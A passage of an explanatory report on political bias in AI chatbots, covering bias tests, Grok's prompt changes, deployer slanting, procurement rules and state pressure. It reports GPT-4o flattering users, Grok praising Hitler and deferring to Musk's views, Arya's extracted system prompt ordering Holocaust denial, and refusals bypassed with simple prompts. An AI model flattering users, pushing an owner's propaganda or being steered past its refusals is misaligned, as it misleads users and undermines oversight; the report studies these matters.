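Refusals can also hide a real change of position. What Grok told liberals about abortion changed a lot between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, but both versions refused so often that Grok's average moved only from 5.10 to 4.72 when Timoneda counted every refusal as a 5, the midpoint of the scale.

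### Training on AI-written text

Future models will learn partly from text written by earlier ones, which could strengthen or weaken a slant over time. Kovač, Perez and colleagues tested this in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), using tweets by US senators. They trained a small model on the tweets, had it write new ones, and mixed these with more of the senators' tweets. They then trained a fresh model on the mixture and repeated the process over 20 generations. An AI judge rated the political lean of the generated tweets.

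The outcome depended on which senators' tweets the researchers started with. When these came entirely from one side, the generated tweets became less extreme over time. When they leaned moderately left, the generated tweets moved further left, and when they leaned moderately right, the generated tweets ended up on the left. Overall, strongly partisan tweets became rarer and neutral ones more common, while the share of mildly partisan tweets stayed about the same.

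The lopsided result for moderate tweets may come from the pretrained models. Each generation started from a fresh one, so any left lean from pretraining would have been reintroduced each time. The experiment did not test this explanation, but it fits the evidence that pretraining text leans left.

If the same thing happened on a large scale, later models would sound more neutral and might keep a mild left lean. But the experiment used models with one to two billion parameters, far smaller than those behind the leading assistants, so this is a large extrapolation. It also left out human editors and preference training, either of which could lead to a different result.

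The amount of AI-written text probably matters too. In a related test on ordinary tweets, Kovač and colleagues measured the quality and variety of the writing rather than its politics. They saw almost no change when AI wrote one-sixteenth of the text added in each generation. Quality and variety fell as that share rose, then levelled off once AI wrote about half.

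## Why do developers shape political answers, and how do they do it?

Developers cannot avoid shaping political answers, because every choice of training examples, raters and instructions affects those answers. Most say they want neutrality, probably in large part because a slanted assistant would drive away customers and cause political trouble. Their methods can make a model treat the two sides more alike, but none removes every kind of slant. xAI, the developer of Grok, is the clearest case of a company changing answers to suit its owner.

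### Competing motives

ChatGPT and Claude have users in both parties, and users who find one assistant biased can switch to another. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT works as a tool for learning only if people trust it to be objective. Anthropic states in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that it wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair. Neither company mentions sales, but a commercial motive is easy to infer.

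Politics is also a small part of what people use assistants for, which limits what a developer could earn by taking a side, while one embarrassing answer can damage the whole product. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) put these shares at only about 10% and just over 5%, even on Election Day.

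Developers also want to avoid lawsuits and regulation. In August 2025 Meta settled a lawsuit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist whom its assistant had falsely linked to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. As part of the settlement, Starbuck became an adviser to Meta on political bias.

The evidence that political pressure influenced OpenAI and Anthropic is mostly timing. Both published tests of political bias within four months of the Trump administration's order on "woke AI". The Ars Technica article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* suggests that OpenAI's timing may not have been a coincidence, and Fortune (2025) discussed Anthropic's announcement in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI". But Anthropic had been training models to be even-handed since early 2024 and reporting bias results since February 2025. The order may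 have had more effect on how prominently Anthropic advertised this work than on whether the company did it.

Developers' desire to be accurate is harder to separate from their other motives. During the midterms, Anthropic's safeguards pointed users to reliable sources of voting information, but a company might do this because it cares about accuracy or only because it fears headlines about wrong polling dates.

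The incentive to please users pushes developers in the opposite direction. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. The company admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The views of owners and staff could also shape a model's answers, but outsiders can rarely show that they do. Urfi (2026), in *Választási információkat nyújt az amerikaiaknak a Claude*, points out that Anthropic spends heavily on candidates it favours while promising that its chatbot will inform voters impartially. That is a conflict of interest, but it isn't evidence that the spending has changed Claude's answers. Critics often blame liberal employees for the left lean of most models, but pretraining text and raters' preferences could produce the same lean.

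### Musk and Grok

Elon Musk's influence on Grok, which he owns, is visible because he complains about its answers in public. Grok also replies to posts on Musk's social network, X, where everyone can see its mistakes.

On 14 May 2025 Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about unrelated subjects, including baseball. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had made similar claims. xAI said an unauthorised change to the system prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It did not name the person responsible, but promised to publish Grok's system prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

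In June a user asked Grok whether the left or the right had committed more political violence in the United States since 2016, and Grok answered that the right had. Musk called this a "major fail", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and said he was working on it. On 4 July he announced that Grok had improved significantly. Within days, Grok's published system prompt included instructions to assume that subjective views in the media were biased and not to shy away from well-substantiated "politically incorrect" claims.

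On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in a series of antisemitic posts. xAI deleted posts and removed the line about politically incorrect claims. When it apologized four days later, it instead blamed a software update, live for 16 hours, that had brought back old instructions. One of these told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it copied extremist users. If that account is right, a few sentences of instructions were enough to cause the failure without any change to the underlying model.

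Grok 4, released the next day, sometimes looked up Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians. xAI explained that when users asked the model what it thought, it reasoned that it had no opinions and searched for what Musk or the company had said. xAI then changed the model's instructions to discourage this. An owner's views can therefore affect a model's answers even if nobody tells the model to follow them.

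Musk's complaint, his promise to act, the new instructions and the rightward shift measured in Grok's answers are together strong evidence that Musk influenced those answers. It is unclear how much of the shift came from instructions and how much from retraining, because xAI published only the instructions. Musk's control is far from complete, since Grok 4.3 still gave more left-leaning than right-leaning answers in the Washington Post's test a year later.

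### What the companies promise

| Developer | Stated aim | What this means for a contested question |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Objective by default, with the user in control | Cover the legitimate views, but argue one side if the user asks |
| Anthropic | Political even-handedness | Offer balanced information and no unsolicited opinions, but make the best case for most views on request |
| Google | A range of views | Don't take a side unless the user asks for one |
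| Meta | Articulate both sides | Answer more political questions, and refuse neither side more often |
| xAI | Truth-seeking | Make well-supported claims even if they are politically incorrect |

OpenAI's policy is part of its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. Anthropic's similar document, which it calls a constitution, compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. The first four policies would all permit the balanced answer on the minimum wage and rule out the selective one, unless the user had asked for a one-sided case. xAI promises truth rather than balance, which gives more discretion to whoever decides what is true.

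These policies mainly apply to the companies' own products. Anthropic says businesses building on Claude don't have to follow its standards on even-handedness and can configure the model to reflect their own values.

Anthropic applies its policy through the system prompt and what it calls character training, which rewards a model for answers that fit a written list of traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Another is to acknowledge the importance of traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive views.

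### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, covers 100 topics taken from party platforms and cultural disputes. OpenAI wrote five questions for each topic, about 500 in all. One is neutral, one is mildly liberal, one is mildly conservative, and two use emotionally charged language, one from each side. On immigration, for example, the neutral question asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative question describes an invasion and asks why the military isn't being used.

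GPT-5 then grades each answer for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side when the user didn't ask for that
- refusing without a good reason

The grader combines these into a score from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). In an example reproduced by The Decoder, a one-sided answer scored 0.67 and a balanced one scored 0. Among the older models, GPT-4o scored at most 0.107 and o3 at most 0.138. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. The models showed more bias on charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones.

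The score doesn't distinguish left-leaning answers from equally slanted right-leaning ones, so the 30% fall doesn't show whether ChatGPT moved left or right. OpenAI also left out answers that use web search, where the choice of sources can add its own slant.

OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most of those responses have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses is higher. If 5.75% of responses were political, as with Claude conversations, fewer than 0.2% of those would show signs of bias. That is still very low, but it depends on OpenAI's own definition of bias.

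### Anthropic's test

Anthropic's test, published a month later, compares answers in pairs, such as an essay defending Republican health policy and one defending the Democrats' policy. It has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, covering nine kinds of task, from formal essays to funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether both answers in a pair showed similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score. The test separately recorded how often a model refused and how often it mentioned opposing views.

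Phan, Kim and colleagues later ran Anthropic's public test on newer models, in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), with GPT-5.5 as the grader. These are the even-handedness scores from both runs:

| Developer | Anthropic's run, November 2025 | Outside run, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 97% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 91% |
| xAI | Grok 4: 96% | Grok 4.3: 53% |
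| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 95% | Claude Opus 4.7: 90% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 89% | GPT-5.5: 90% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick: 66% | Not tested |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the grader differed and the instructions probably did too. In the first run, Claude, Grok and Llama had their usual system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Claude's prompt included an instruction to be even-handed, which may have raised its score. Grok's 43-point drop is too large to ignore, but nobody can tell how much of it comes from the model without running both versions under the same conditions.

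Anthropic's own figures for its newer models are higher. *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* reports 95% for Opus 4.7, five points above the outside run. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and the refusal rate fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. Much of the gain came from treating requests for humorous political stories more equally.

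### Can companies grade themselves?

Each company chose the questions, the definition of bias and the grader for its own test, and results can differ a lot when somebody else makes those choices. When Meta released Llama 4, for example, it reported that the model refused fewer than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics. In Anthropic's test, Llama 4 refused 9%, the highest rate of the six models.

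Anthropic's best reply is that it published its prompts, code and grading instructions, so others can check the results. OpenAI's post gives sample questions and only a simplified version of its grading instructions. Anthropic also ranked two competitors slightly above its own models, and Claude still scored level with GPT-5.5 in the outside run that used an OpenAI grader.

When Anthropic tried other graders, GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Agreement between models doesn't prove that they are right, because they may share blind spots. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes one disagreement, in which GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair even though one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. This disagreement mattered most for Llama 4.

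Open code helps only when a company gives enough detail about each run. In *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), the AI-run site The Stochastic Parrot reports that Anthropic announced 99% scores for three models in October. The site could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error. In its own small test, an outside judge rated two of those models even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. This can't confirm the 99%, because a model with a true rate of 90% would still pass at least 34 pairs more than a quarter of the time.

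Scores this close to 100% may mean either that a model has little bias left or that the test no longer detects the bias that remains.

### A harder test

Phan and colleagues looked for the second possibility. They paired 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded counterparts, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan and gun control with Second Amendment rights. They asked a model to argue that each subject was good, bad, right or wrong, and worded each request five ways, which made 1,000 pairs of requests.

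An AI judge compared the two answers in each pair for 38 techniques of slanted writing, such as hedging only the facts that hurt one side, to produce a "sentiment consistency" score. It also scored how fully each answer did what the user asked, called "helpfulness consistency". The researchers needed both scores because a model can get an undeserved high score on either one. It can look balanced by giving everybody vague answers, or helpful by giving everybody fierce, one-sided answers.

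Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 90% on Anthropic's test, scored 39% for sentiment and 64% for helpfulness on this one. GPT-5.5 scored 38% and 76%. A model can evidently put the same effort into both sides and still use different language for each. Because a pair with slight bias earns partial credit and the judge was told to look for many subtle faults, these percentages are not rates of biased answers.

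The same test gives some outside support to OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o. The average of the two scores rose from 40% for GPT-4o to 65% for GPT-5, but then fell to 43% for GPT-5.2 before rising to 57% for GPT-5.5.

### Neutral instructions and refusals

The easiest way to reduce slant is to tell a model to be neutral. Phan and colleagues tested this by adding Anthropic's public system prompt to Claude Opus 4.7. Claude became more balanced, but mainly by doing less of what the user asked. Sentiment consistency rose from 39% to 51%, while helpfulness fell from 64% to 52%, which left the average of the two unchanged.

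Whether that is a failure depends on the request. An answer that mentions the benefits of gun control may be more helpful to someone who asks how bad it is, but that answer scores lower on the test if it hedges too much. The instructions did make Claude's language more equal, so they are more useful than they appear from the flat average.

Refusing to answer goes further, but it can leave the model's preferences intact. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test by Convovo, a research studio led by Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. Convovo connected directly to two models, asked them which candidate to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, and told them not to hedge. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. GPT picked the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

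The consumer apps refused to answer the same question, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*. OpenAI replied that the apps are what people use. But Parikh later got around the refusals with simple prompts, and the apps' recommendations largely matched the earlier ones.

Users rarely ask AI models how to vote. Such requests made up about 0.01% of US conversations in Anthropic's October sample, and they were much more common for judicial races and ballot measures than for prominent contests. The larger concern is slant in the answers that an app does give. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers to Convovo. If Grok consults similar sources when asked where the candidates stand, a rule against endorsements won't remove the slant.

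### Consistency training

Consistency training is meant to change the model itself. Phan and colleagues began with Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and used an AI model to select about 500 with a clear left and right side. They made two sets of 500 prompts from these issues.

The first set contains requests for praise and criticism of both sides, such as "Tell me how good [a policy] is". A judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores each answer for helpfulness alone. It deducts points for refusals and adds them for thorough answers, whichever side the request favours.

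The second set simply asks the model to "Tell me about" a topic. Gemini has already written two subtly slanted answers for each topic, one left-wing and one right-wing. The judge places the model's answer on a scale between them and awards 4 points for the midpoint, 2 for a slight lean and 1 for a strong lean. It then multiplies this by 3 if the answer is substantive, 1 if it sits on the fence and 0 if it is broken. The possible rewards include:

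| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Balanced and substantive | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Slightly slanted and substantive | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Balanced but vague | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Strongly slanted and substantive | 1 × 3 = 3 |

Multiplying the scores stops the model from earning a high reward through vagueness.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba. Its sentiment consistency rose from 21% to 62% and its helpfulness from 52% to 95%, both higher than the scores of any leading model they tested. GPT-5.5 judged these results, but three other AI judges also ranked the trained model first on average.

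Part of this success comes from the training's similarity to the test. The training and test judges used the same list of slanted techniques, and one of the five test wordings was almost identical to the training prompts. The leading models had no such training. But the trained model's score also rose from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's test, where the requests are worded very differently, so it had learned something more general. Nobody has yet shown that the method works as well on models as large as those behind ChatGPT or Claude.

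The training reduced Qwen's left lean without removing it. The researchers made the model choose between policy proposals and placed it on a scale where Kamala Harris scored −9.6 and Mitt Romney +9.5, based on an AI model's simulation of the politicians' choices. Qwen moved from −8.1 to −5.0, the same score as Claude Opus 4.7. A model can therefore treat requests from both sides much more equally and still favour Democratic policies when it has to choose.

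The method also treats the midpoint between Gemini's left-wing and right-wing sample answers as neutral. If the right-wing answers are milder than the left-wing ones, that midpoint will lean left, and the model will learn the lean as neutrality. The researchers checked that nearly all of Gemini's pairs were clearly distinguishable, but did not check whether the two sides were equally extreme.

The test pairs raise a similar difficulty. One pair is Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer, and Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist who has praised Hitler. An accurate description of Fuentes could reasonably be harsher than one of Piker, and the test could count that difference as bias. Phan and colleagues say that their training targets only contested questions, not consensus positions, but someone still has to decide which questions are contested.

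## How do the businesses and governments that buy models shape what they say?

A business that builds on another company's model can make the model's answers much more partisan, though the slant may be erratic or affect only part of the product. Governments influence models as customers and regulators. The US government's purchasing rules mostly require vendors to disclose information, and there is little evidence that they have changed any model's political slant. China restricts what models can say, and Chinese models refuse far more questions about Chinese politics than American models do.

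### Three ways to change somebody else's model

Suppose an association of restaurant owners rents a model from a developer and wants it to argue against a $15 minimum wage. The easiest way is a system prompt that tells the model to stress job losses and higher menu prices. The association could write or change the prompt in minutes. But models don't always follow instructions, as Roose points out in *The chat-bot culture wars are here*.

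The association could also limit the assistant to searching the association's own reports and a few friendly newspapers. When those sources contain nothing relevant, though, the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

The third method is to train the model further on example answers that oppose the higher wage. This changes the model itself, so the slant can persist without any instructions. It costs more than writing a prompt, and the developer has to allow it. But it may not take much data. Bhatia and colleagues changed a small model's position on immigration with fewer than 10,000 pairs of answers.

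### Truth Search and Arya

Truth Social shapes the answers of its search tool, Truth Search, mainly by restricting its sources. Brookings found little sign that anyone had retrained the tool, which runs on Perplexity's AI search engine, to be conservative. The only clear adjustment was to the outlets it cited, and their articles often had little to do with the question. When the researchers asked about public funding for independent broadcasters, Truth Search cited one article on public broadcasting, along with others about Trump at the United Nations and the Chinese Communist Party.

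Articles like these can't supply an argument against public broadcasting, which probably helps explain why Truth Search came out as "outsider left" on Pew's political quiz despite its conservative sources. It might answer questions about the week's news more conservatively, since the articles would be relevant, but the quizzes didn't test this.

Gab's Arya gave conservative answers to almost every question. Pew's quiz placed it in the category furthest to the right, "faith and flag conservative". It was also the most conservative of the seven chatbots on both scales of the Political Compass.

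Arya's answers were also erratic. Brookings asked it 80 questions three times each, and its answers varied on 34 of them (42.5%). Some of these differences may have been as small as "agree" and "strongly agree", but Arya occasionally gave three different answers to one question. It also garbled the options, producing phrases such as "agreeStrongly". The researchers entered the most common answer into each quiz, so the final scores made Arya look more consistent than it was.

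Brookings attributes Arya's conservatism to further training. Outsiders can't confirm this because, as the Blue Square Alliance, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, has noted, Gab has disclosed little about how it built the model. At least in 2024, Gab also used a system prompt. Gilbert's *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* reports that Arya listed its instructions when given prompts designed to reveal them. The list included instructions to believe that "the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated" and to oppose vaccines.

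### Why the Washington Post found a left-leaning Arya

In the Washington Post's June 2026 test, Arya gave only left-leaning arguments in 50% of its answers, only right-leaning ones in 3%, and both in 47%, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

The most likely explanation is that the Post tested Arya without Gab's instructions. The newspaper used its own system prompt, which Schaul reports covered matters such as length and reading level. If Gab uses a prompt in its app to tell Arya to be conservative, the Post would have measured the underlying model without that prompt. That model may well lean left for the same reasons as its competitors. The Decoder suggests that Grok's left-leaning answers come from training on the same data as other chatbots, or on their outputs, and the same could be true of Arya.

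New York Times reporters connected to Grok directly and added the system prompts that xAI had used at various times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. This largely recreated Grok's earlier behaviour on 41 political questions. System prompts can therefore account for much of a product's slant, and they may explain more of Grok's rightward shift in 2025 than Brookings assumed when it attributed the shift mainly to further training.

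Arya's results have other possible explanations. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests, and choosing an option on a quiz is a different task from writing a short answer. Gab didn't respond to the Post's request for comment. Anyone could check the main explanation by asking Arya the Post's questions in Gab's own app.

### Which prompts move a model?

In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) measured how far different prompts could shift a model's answers. They wrote 200 yes-or-no questions, half about economic freedom and half about personal freedom. One asked whether the state should stop using taxes to subsidise art. They used prompts to push each model left, then right, and compared how often it answered yes.

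Researchers first tried system prompts with a simple label, such as "Answer based on a left ideology". They then added positions on nine issues, including gun control and healthcare. Neither version had much effect on most of the models, including GPT-4.1. The exceptions were GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and a small Google model, Gemma 2.

Example answers had a larger effect. The researchers put four political questions in the user's message, each with a left-wing or right-wing answer, and then asked the test question. Most models' answers shifted substantially, mainly on economics, and the shift grew as the number of examples rose from one to nine.

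But much of this shift may not have been political. The researchers also tested the models on questions with the meaning reversed. A model that had adopted right-wing economics should then have switched from yes to no on the art subsidy, but most models moved opposite to the expected direction. The examples may just have changed how readily these models answered yes. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that some models had also seen similar questionnaires in training.

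Only Gemma 2 and the two GPT-5 models kept moving in the expected direction. The same three had responded to system prompts, so the study doesn't show that system prompts are useless on models whose answers can be shifted reliably. In a final experiment with both versions of the questions and six languages, the two GPT-5 models shifted on both scales in every language. Most of the others shifted only a little, and Llama 3.3 barely moved in English.

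One-word answers also don't show the kind of slant a deployer is most likely to want. Even if a system prompt doesn't change a model's answer from yes to no, it could still make the model leave the benefits of a higher minimum wage out of a paragraph on the subject.

### The US government as a buyer

President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), signed on 23 July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritising historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledging uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

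The order also forbids developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or the developer makes them easy for the user to see. A vendor can meet the requirement to be open about these judgments by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specification or its test results. In practice, this part of the order is close to a ban on slant that is both hidden and deliberate, so a left lean that a model picked up by accident from its pretraining text might not violate it.

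In December 2025 Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, issued memo M-26-04, which tells agencies how to apply the order. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, sets out two levels of documentation:

| Level | What the agency requests from the vendor |
|---|---|
| Every purchase of a language model | An acceptable use policy; a summary of the model, system or data, often covering training, risks and test scores; guides for users; a way to report answers that break the principles |
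| Extra information, if the agency wants it | System prompts and filters; training steps that affect accuracy; results and methods of bias tests; training done outside the United States; changes made to comply with other governments' rules; changes made by a vendor that isn't the developer |

The last item matters because agencies often buy models through resellers, which can add their own prompts, filters or training. Without it, an agency might receive test results for the developer's model but use a product that behaves differently.

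The memo suggests comparing answers to paired political prompts, as Anthropic's test does, but it lets vendors choose their own test and sets no pass mark. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies have to revise existing contracts only where practicable, and at the latest before extending them. National security systems are exempt, although the memo encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where they can.

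Enforcement begins with a complaint. Suppose an employee at a benefits agency notices that the agency's AI assistant praises one party's welfare policy and disparages the other's. The employee reports the answer, and the agency asks the vendor to fix it. If the vendor refuses, the agency can end the contract for default and charge the vendor for removing the system. To support this, the memo directs agencies to make meeting the relevant requirements a condition of eligibility and payment. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

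Departments have been turning the memo into purchasing rules. In guidance from May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) said agencies must enforce the two principles. The Pentagon issued its guidance on 20 October. That guidance makes compliance mandatory and supplies three templates, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). The first helps the office that needs a model choose which documents to request, the second lists what bidders must submit, and the third provides contract wording. Staff can adapt all three to the risk of each purchase.

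In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon had already made "model objectivity" a buying standard, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ruled out models with ideological "tuning". The legal commentary *Governance as a "Blocker"* objects that the strategy does not define "model objectivity". Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees in the institute's *Tech leader* that military AI must be factually accurate, but asks what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions.

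### Are the purchasing rules neutral?

The case for the rules is strongest where a model gets facts wrong. The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers in its images, because its developer had put diversity ahead of accuracy. An agency also has good reason to reject a model that favours one side, because citizens of every party pay for federal systems and have to rely on them. The rules apply to what the government buys, and the order warns against regulating how models work in the private market.

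The main objection is that the order defines bias in one side's terms. All its examples of ideology come from the left, including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which are contested political ideas but also subjects of empirical research. If an analyst at a housing agency asks whether lenders treat black and white applicants differently, answering truthfully may require discussing evidence for one of those concepts. A cautious vendor could decide it's safer to train the model to avoid the subject.

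Vought's memo repeats the order's neutrality principle almost word for word but drops "such as DEI", so its version could apply equally to right-wing dogma. But the order remains in force with its original wording, and agencies decide which complaints to pursue. A future Democratic president could use the same contract terms with a different list of dogmas.

The exception for slant that a user asks for creates a different problem. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Stanford researcher Hall (2025) imagines a user asking whether the law should restrict gender-affirming care for minors. The assistant finds support for trans inclusion in the user's earlier chats and makes only the case against restrictions. The user didn't ask for a one-sided answer, but the company could argue that the user's history prompted it. Hall would have the assistant offer a choice of political perspectives,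 so users know when they are getting a slanted answer.

### Have the rules changed any models?

There is little sign that the order has moved models to the right. Apart from Grok, the mainstream chatbots that Brookings tested after the order had not moved right. Most models still leaned left in the Post's test 11 months after the order, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol still overwhelmingly picked Democrats in Convovo's test before the midterms.

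The lower bias that OpenAI reported for its GPT-5 models isn't evidence that the order worked. The company released GPT-5 in August 2025, about two weeks after Trump signed the order, so it must have done most of the training earlier.

These tests could still miss an effect because they examined only products and models available to the public. A vendor could sell agencies a version with a different system prompt and leave its consumer assistant unchanged. The order may also have encouraged companies to test for bias and publish the results, which would be a success for a disclosure policy even if the models' answers stayed the same.

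### Pressure from state officials

State attorneys general have tried to influence what companies' assistants tell the public. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent demands to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta over how their chatbots responded when asked to compare the five most recent presidents' records on antisemitism. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI had put Trump last. In his office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, Bailey calls this misleading given Trump's support for Israel.

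Bailey relied on a state law against deceptive business practices, arguing that the companies may have advertised their chatbots as neutral while training them to distort facts. He demanded all their internal records on how they select or censor inputs. He also suggested that they could lose a federal legal protection for platforms that host other people's content.

A state can punish a company for lying about its product, so a consumer-protection case would be plausible if a developer promised to treat both parties equally but secretly instructed its model to favour one. But a ranking of presidents is largely a matter of opinion, and the First Amendment protects political opinion especially strongly.

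In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not use their regulatory powers to coerce private companies into suppressing speech. It ruled for the National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, which had accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to cut ties with it. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said the ruling meant Bailey could not use the threat of an investigation to change how chatbots rank Trump. Kazaryan and Haek point out that Bailey had earlier sued the Biden administration for putting similar pressure on social media companies.

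A weak legal case can still put pressure on a company. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Platformer that the legal rule doesn't matter if companies would rather appease politicians than fight them. Internal emails handed over in an investigation can also embarrass a company that would have won in court. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment to Platformer or didn't reply. Bailey had not written to xAI, even though Grok had been praising Hitler that same week.

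Officials can also have political ties to a company's competitors. Texas attorney general Ken Paxton sued OpenAI in October 2026 while running for the US Senate with backing from Elon Musk, whose chatbot Grok competes with ChatGPT (Klibanoff, 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). This tie is a reason to examine the suit's claims closely, though it doesn't show that the suit lacks merit.

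An inquiry into sycophancy might affect a model's political answers without officials having to decide which party deserves better treatment. In June 2026, a coalition of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on a long list of subjects, including sycophancy (Goddard, 2026, *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*). The list did not mention partisan bias, but a model that flatters users less would probably also tailor its political answers to them less.

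### After the midterms

Congress can investigate AI companies too. In March 2025 the Republican congressman Jim Jordan subpoenaed 16 technology companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor their AI products. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and could use the same power to ask whether the Trump administration has pushed models to the right.

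An executive order from November 2026 may make that harder. Wakeman (2026), in *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress*, reports that agencies can suspend or bar contractors that don't comply with it. The White House describes the order as protection against congressional overreach in *President Donald J. Trump Protects the Executive's Privileges and Enhances Efficiencies* (2026). The order covers federal contractors in general, but a congressional committee would want records like the system prompts and bias tests that AI vendors give agencies under Vought's memo, and the White House may now have more say over whether the committee gets them.

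### China's rules on generated content

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites people to subvert state power or that harms national unity. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government.

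A Chinese technical standard published in 2024 sets numerical targets. Developers must prepare at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set includes questions on China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model has to discuss these subjects in a way the authorities will accept and can't pass by avoiding them.

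Political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu reported in 2026 on how Chinese and American models answered 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused less than 3%.

A gap that large is hard to explain without China's rules, but refusal rates don't measure all of the government's influence. The Llama 2 experiment by Waight and colleagues showed that state-scripted news in pretraining text can make a model more favourable to China's government without making it refuse anything. The rules also don't make a model neutral about other countries' politics. DeepSeek V4 Pro was one of the most left-leaning models on American issues in the Post's test.

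## Do users want an assistant that agrees with them?

Users want agreement to some extent. In experiments, people prefer an assistant that agrees with them to one that challenges them. But when researchers also offer a balanced answer, most people approve of it almost as much as one that takes their side. Democrats and Republicans also tend to choose different assistants, though this doesn't prove that they are looking for slanted answers.

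Economists asked the same question about newspapers long before chatbots existed. Their theories help explain when a company gains by slanting its product and when it gains by staying neutral.

### What newspaper readers want

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) assumes that readers like news that fits their beliefs but dislike slant. Slant here means selecting details, as in the selective answer on the minimum wage. For example, when unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, one newspaper runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow" and leaves out the earlier rate, while another runs "Turnaround in Sight" and leaves out the level.

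Suppose the facts, the reader's belief and the newspaper's report all have a position on one scale. The facts are at d and the reader's belief is at b. The newspaper adds a slant s, so it reports d + s. A reader who pays a price P for the paper gets

utility = ū − χs² − φ(d + s − b)² − P

Here ū is the value of reading the news at all, χ is how much the reader dislikes slant, and φ is how much the reader dislikes being contradicted. Because of the squares, a report twice as far from the reader's belief is four times as unpleasant.

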